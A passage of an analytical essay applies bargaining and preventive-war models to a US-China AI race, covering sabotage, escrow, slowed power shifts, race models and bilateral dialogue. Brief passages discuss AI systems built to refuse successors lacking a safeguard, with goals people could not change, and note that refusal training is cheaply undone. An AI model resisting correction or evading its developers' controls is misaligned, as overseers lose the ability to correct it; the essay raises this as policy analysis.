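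Mueller points out that governments and companies have to pay most of the cost of protection in advance, and that security measures can slow the research they protect. An attacker can also look for whichever weakness remains. Private companies, which own most of the AI industry in the United States, may resist the expense if they are not convinced that they need the protection.

Hardening data centres also conflicts with the proposal for mutual sabotage, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable, so a government cannot fully pursue both. Delaney notes that someone who favours that proposal should want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, while someone who wants the United States to race ahead should want them to harden their data centres.

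Mueller argues that most measures to protect an AI programme give a state little extra power to attack, so they should not alarm its rivals much. This is doubtful if the rival fears the programme itself. In the worked example, a laggard facing a decisive, lasting lead can expect 3.8 from war but only 1 from peace if the leader sets the terms. If better protection rules out sabotage, the laggard still has that reason to go to war, and it may attack before the protection is complete.

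The second part of the Rideout strategy deals with this problem better, because it reduces what a side loses by falling behind. If a laggard's defences kept the leader's chance of winning from rising above 0.6, the laggard could expect between 3.52 from peace under a greedy leader and 5.68 under a generous one. Fighting the greedy leader would still be better for the laggard, but by only 0.28, compared with 2.8 if the lead were decisive. A leader that wants to avoid an attack may therefore benefit from its rival's defences as well as its own.

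## Whether an agreement could still hold

Good defences take years to build, and power may shift between two rivals before the defences are ready. The rivals would then need an agreement that the side gaining power will still want to keep once it is stronger. The worked example shows how much such an agreement has to guarantee when δ is 0.9, the lifetime prize is 10 and each side loses 1.2 in a war.

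### The size of the missing commitment

Suppose again that the leader's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 for good. Even if the laggard gets all of this year's prize, it will prefer peace only if it also gets about 3.1 of the 10 that the prize is worth from next year on. It can count on at most 2.2, which is what remains if the leader takes no more than it could get through war. The shortfall is about 0.9, or 9% of the prize in every later year.

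If the leader takes everything it can, the shortfall is the full 3.1. A remedy that supplies 0.9 makes a deal possible with a restrained leader, while one that supplies 3.1 would make a deal possible with any leader.

The leader would be much better off making the deal, since what it kept would still be worth 6.2 today, compared with 3.8 if the laggard attacks now. But it has no way to make its guarantee believable.

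### Slowing the shift

Spreading the rise in the leader's chance of winning over three years is enough for an agreement to hold if the leader is restrained, but the rise has to take about six years if the leader is greedy. With six equal yearly steps, the leader's chance of winning reaches only 0.57 next year, and a war at that point is still worth slightly more than 3.1 to the laggard. The laggard can therefore get what it needs next year by threatening to fight, without having to trust anyone, and the same is true at each later step.

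Patience makes this much harder. If δ is 0.98, the rise would have to be spread over about 32 equal yearly steps, which fits Krainin's finding that slow shifts can also end in war.

An agreement to go slowly is easier to enforce than a promise to share the prize later, because the laggard may discover a breach while it is still strong enough to respond. The two sides could agree on stages, with the leader pausing at each one until the laggard has caught up or received something in return. An intelligence explosion would make such a deal much harder to keep. A leader whose AI could complete the whole shift in power in months would have to hold it back for years, and the laggard might have only weeks to notice a breach.

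### Paying in advance

The leader might have things to offer besides the disputed prize, such as money, chips or territory elsewhere. An immediate transfer worth 0.8 would satisfy the laggard if the leader will be restrained later, and 2.8 would be enough even if the leader will be greedy. A leader that handed over 2.8 and then took the whole prize from next year on would still end up with 6.2.

The payment helps only if the leader can't take it back. A laggard that will soon have to give in to every demand would also have to return gold or islands. Online access to the leader's AI is an even weaker guarantee, since the leader can switch it off.

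If the laggard received a copy of the weights of the leader's best model, it could keep them and use them to limit the shift in power. If the leader's chance of winning then rose only to 0.8, a deal with a restrained leader would become possible. But the laggard could also use the model to prepare an attack, or let others steal it.

Patell and Guest consider having the leader place assets in escrow with a neutral third party, which the leader would forfeit if it misbehaved. To restrain a greedy leader, the deposit would have to be worth more than the missing 3.1. A sum that seems enormous today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer, so they suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows.

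They also see a problem with returning the assets, because the leader could wait until it had them back and then attack. One answer is to keep a large number of the leader's AI chips permanently in another country, where the leader could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant leader might try to recover the chips by force, but it would then have to strike both the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

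### Bargaining over power itself

The two sides could also negotiate over how far power will shift. Fearon studied this kind of bargaining in a 1996 working paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. High ground on a border is a simple example, because a state that gives it up will be weaker in the next dispute. Fearon found that a state may do better to concede gradually than to fight, as long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly. War becomes a danger when a small concession would greatly increase the other side's power.

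*Bargaining over Power* (2011), by the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, presents a model in which shifts in power never cause war if both sides know the facts and can negotiate over the sources of their power. The rising side would rather limit its growth in power than face an attack.

In the worked example, a leader that limits its chance of winning to 0.56 gets about 6.1 in total, compared with 3.8 if the laggard attacked now. A war after the shift would be worth 3.2 to the laggard, just enough to make waiting worthwhile however greedy the leader is. If the limit were 0.8, the laggard would get 3.2 only if the leader chose to be restrained.

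Chadefaux concludes that shifts in power lead to war only when such negotiations are impossible or too costly. He gives three possible reasons: a state may need its strength against a third country, domestic politics may get in the way, and some sources of power may be hard to trade. All three could apply to AI. The United States would be reluctant to accept a limit that weakened it against Russia as well as China, and its AI companies would probably resist one. AI may also be hard to trade because the AI that might help win a war is largely the same AI that might discover medicines or run factories.

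Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and closely bound together. Inspectors who looked closely enough to check a limit might therefore learn commercial secrets or find military weaknesses.

Chips with built-in controls could help enforce a limit, though Patell and Guest report that the technology may take several more years to develop. Fearon's warning about sudden jumps is harder to answer, because if an AI system might unexpectedly gain a decisive ability, nobody can be sure that a small permitted improvement will have a small effect.

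### Watching for a secret build-up

States often become stronger because they choose to. In the model Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro present in *Known Unknowns* (2014), a state will not start a dangerous build-up if it knows its rival can see it, because the build-up would provoke a preventive war. If the rival may not see it, the state has a reason to build in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete. The rival may then attack on suspicion alone. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which investigators found no active nuclear weapons programme.

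Suppose the leader and the laggard will stay equal, and split the prize equally, unless the leader secretly builds a decisive, lasting lead. Holding back is worth 5 to the leader. A secret project would be worth 9.5 if it succeeded, but 3.8 if the laggard discovered it in time and war followed. Ignoring the project's cost, the leader has reason to hold back only if the chance of timely discovery is at least 79%.

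The laggard has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of a secret project is above 27%. A leader that is building nothing may therefore want inspections as much as the laggard does.

Reaching 79% would be hard with AI. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to check both that the AI systems it knows about are safe for it and that no others exist. The second check might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country to rule out secret data centres. Even then, a better algorithm could make a permitted data centre more dangerous without changing its appearance.

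For detection to prevent a build-up, the laggard must also be able to respond with war or sabotage, and the leader's government must be able to stop the build-up. If commercial competition drives AI progress, the shift in power may continue without the government deciding to seek dominance.

### If AI makes the prize larger

AI might create so much wealth that even a small share would satisfy the laggard. Suppose the prize triples to 3 a year starting next year, while the costs of war stay the same. The lifetime prize from next year on is then 30. The leader could get 25.8 of it by fighting, which leaves at most 4.2 for the laggard. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.2, about 4.8, to the laggard.

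Whether this is enough depends on how a war would affect the growth. If war prevents it, fighting now is still worth only 3.8 to the laggard, which does better by waiting. If the winner keeps the growth, the two sides are fighting over 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, and fighting is worth 14 − 1.2 = 12.8 to the laggard, which has an even chance of winning.

| Yearly prize from next year | War now if it prevents the growth | War now if the winner keeps the growth | Peace with a generous leader | Peace if the leader sets the terms |
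|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 4.78 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 44.3 | 11.08 | 8.92 |

Abundance helps an agreement hold only if war would destroy that abundance. If growth triples the prize and the winner of a war would keep it all, the laggard's motive to fight becomes about ten times as large, because it has an even chance of winning now and will soon have only a one in ten chance. With a tripled prize, the laggard has reason to fight if it thinks the growth has more than an 11% chance of surviving a war.

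A war might also delay the growth without preventing it. Even if the leader were generous, the delay would have to last about 22 years before the laggard would prefer to wait. The loss of chip factories would probably not hold back the world economy for that long.

These figures assume that each extra unit of the prize is worth as much as the last. A government that was already rich might prefer a small, safe share of great wealth to an even chance of winning nearly all of it. That preference would make peace easier in a dispute over money. But greater wealth wouldn't let more countries dominate the world, so it would do less to settle a dispute over security or political control.

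### AI that refuses to dominate others

A leader could also try to make itself unable to dominate other countries. Patell and Guest call such steps "foreclosure guarantees". One version would put respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their AI systems should behave. An AI system built this way would refuse to help subjugate another country, even if its own government ordered it to.

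The laggard would not need complete confidence in such a safeguard. Suppose it keeps half the prize from next year on if the safeguard works and gets nothing if the safeguard fails. It then has reason to keep the peace if it thinks the safeguard has more than a 62% chance of working.

A safeguard that works at first may still fail later. The laggard would prefer peace only if the yearly risk of failure were below about 7%. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, each would need about a 97% chance of preserving the safeguard. Patell and Guest suggest that AI systems could refuse to help build any successor that lacks it. They warn that this would be very hard to achieve, and that AI whose goals people could not change would be dangerous if those goals were wrong.

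A more immediate difficulty is that users can already get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A well-behaved AI could also help with ordinary research that led to a new weapon, which the leader could then use without the AI.

Patell and Guest also consider building the limits into weapons. An "active shield" could fire only in response to an attack. If most of the leader's new weapons worked this way, AI could greatly improve the leader's defences while adding little to its chance of winning a war it started. The laggard could then refuse new demands more safely. But the weapon would have to detect an attack reliably, and each side would have a reason to try to fool it. A rule that stops a weapon from working inside certain borders would be simpler, because the weapon would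 only need to detect its location.

Another idea is to automatically disable important American systems, such as military data centres, if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which sanctions would return after a complaint unless the UN Security Council voted to prevent it. The more damaging the automatic penalty, the more certain the leader would want to be that its rival couldn't set it off with false evidence.

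Changes to American law would be easier to make but provide weaker guarantees. Congress could demand a greater say before the president starts a war. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A quick attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest think each of their near-term measures would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might be enough.

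### Pledges and an AI cartel

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. But if the laggard expects the leader's chance of winning to rise to 0.9, it gives up its last good opportunity to fight by keeping the promise, and the leader will have no way to compensate it afterwards. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats the promises as a foundation for other measures.

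One of those measures is more useful in the bargaining model. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind. If both countries managed this, their relative power would stay about the same and neither would have a preventive motive. But he presents it as a policy for the United States, and a country that invests to avoid falling behind may pull ahead instead. The plan would be more reassuring if it also helped China keep up.

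Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable by using distinct hardware, digital markers or special safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to markets or get help with the cost of compliance.

A cartel like this could make some military build-ups visible, which would help in the situation Debs and Monteiro describe. It would do little about a civilian research system that its owner could quickly turn to military use. Vaynman and Volpe also expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, so their proposal assumes that nobody gains a lasting lead of 0.9. The cartel might help keep a small shift from growing, but they did not design it to make a large shift safe.

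In the same volume, Karl Mueller considers rewards for staying at peace, such as joint AI development or technology exchanges. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards could give a laggard a reason not to attack, but they are less helpful for controlling a leader that no longer needs anything from its rival. Mueller also notes that an AI project shared by several countries might reassure China, even as a non-member, if China believed that America's allies would moderate American behaviour.

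### What models of the race leave out

These remedies would matter less if the two governments preferred not to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. A country improves its chance of reaching AGI first if it accelerates while its rival develops at the normal pace, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a loss from the added danger.

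For example, suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 6. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 70%, so it expects 7.6 minus the shared loss. If that loss is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If the loss is 2, accelerating alone brings 5.6, so each country will be cautious if it expects the other to be.

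Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and safer development brings good returns in the meantime. If the shared loss is 1, caution has to bring an extra benefit of about 0.07 per round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each, and 0.6 when the chance is 50%. An agreement that works now may therefore fail as AGI approaches.

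Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In his model, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when a country deploys AGI, because a country that waits will suffer the same catastrophe if its rival deploys. Suppose deployment costs 1, has an 80% chance of being safe, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that does 20 in damage to each country. A country would expect to gain from deploying only if the prize were worth more than 6.25, but fear of coming second makes it deploy once the prize is worth 1.25.

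The size of the catastrophe stops mattering only if each country compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. If both countries could hold back, they would avoid the catastrophe, and its size would matter again. Tan argues that his comparison fits a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the decision to start one. The distinction is reasonable, but a race under way can still stop if both sides have a way to stop it.

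Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. With the same figures, the losing country would have to receive about 44% of it to stop both from deploying too early. He suggests a treaty that commits the winner to share, but once the winner is dominant, it has the same reason to break that promise as the leader in the worked example. Tan also expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but cause a sprint near the end. He expects the country behind to deploy an unsafe system of its own when it learns that its rival is about to win. In the bargaining model, the country behind might attack instead.

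A gap in ability can also undermine a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries choosing between racing and pausing, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing country wins. In one case, the winner takes everything and even a modest advantage in ability matters a great deal. When the countries are equally capable and a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good, each will pause if it trusts the other to. But if the leader would have an 88% chance of winning when both paused, the laggard does better to keep racing when the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

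Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a pause easier to agree on. They cite opinion polls, expert statements and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence that a government would give up a lead it thought decisive. In the model, a pause is easier to agree on when the winner's advantage is smaller, which is another reason to limit how far power can shift.

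These three models leave out the option to attack, which Root (2026) includes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his first model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry more unstable. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. A shared danger, unlike a promise to share the prize, gives the leader its own reason to hold back, and that reason may last after the leader has become stronger.

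### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel to handle AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

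The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident or a rogue AI system for an attack by the other, which would reduce the danger of pre-emptive war. It does much less to reduce the danger of preventive war, because neither country has agreed in these talks to limit its AI capabilities, slow its progress or accept inspections. A laggard that expected a decisive American lead before September 2026 had much the same reason to expect one afterwards.

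The two sides could still use the dialogue to negotiate such limits. Patell and Guest also think regular meetings can help with changing intentions, because each side gets fresh evidence about what the other wants. But private assurances prove little, because a side can easily give them without meaning them.

### Restraining a leader whose lead is fading

At the peak of a temporary lead, the laggard is the side that must make a believable promise. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.9 this year and will fall to 0.5 next year. Even if the leader takes all of this year's prize, it would need about 7.6 of the remaining 10 to prefer peace, but it can count on at most 6.2. The laggard would have to credibly promise the other 1.4 or so.

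Slowing the change can make a deal possible here too, but the laggard's catch-up would have to take at least six years, compared with three for the leader's rise. Greater wealth again helps only if war would destroy it. If the prize triples next year, peace is worth up to 15.6 to the leader. That is more than the 7.8 it would get from a war that prevents the growth, but less than the 24 from a war that lets the winner keep it.

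Making the laggard's progress visible is less useful than making the leader's visible. While the leader is dominant and greedy, the laggard gets nothing from peace and would be only 0.2 worse off in a war, so the threat of an attack may not stop it from trying to catch up. The leader would also be able to see when its last chance to strike had come.

Active shields and AI systems that refuse to dominate others would restrain a leader with either kind of lead, as long as they were in place before the peak. Escrow could too, but the deposit would have to stay out of the leader's hands until the laggard had caught up. The deposit might also have to be larger, because in Patell and Guest's model, a leader that fears being overtaken will keep its promise only if the penalty exceeds its gain from domination plus what it expects to lose if its rival catches up.

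That extra fear would be smaller if the laggard accepted the same limits. Patell and Guest mostly examine what the United States could do alone, and leave restraint by several countries to further research. A shared arrangement seems especially valuable when a lead is fading, because the leader needs reassurance about what its rival will do after catching up.

Limiting the size of the shift can remove both sides' motive to strike. If the leader's chance of winning never goes above 0.56, a war fought at the leader's peak is worth 4.4 to the leader, while peace is worth about 4.42, even if the laggard later takes everything it can. The laggard also does slightly better by waiting than by attacking before the leader's chance rises. Neither side then has to trust the other to be generous later, but both still have to be sure that the limit is holding.
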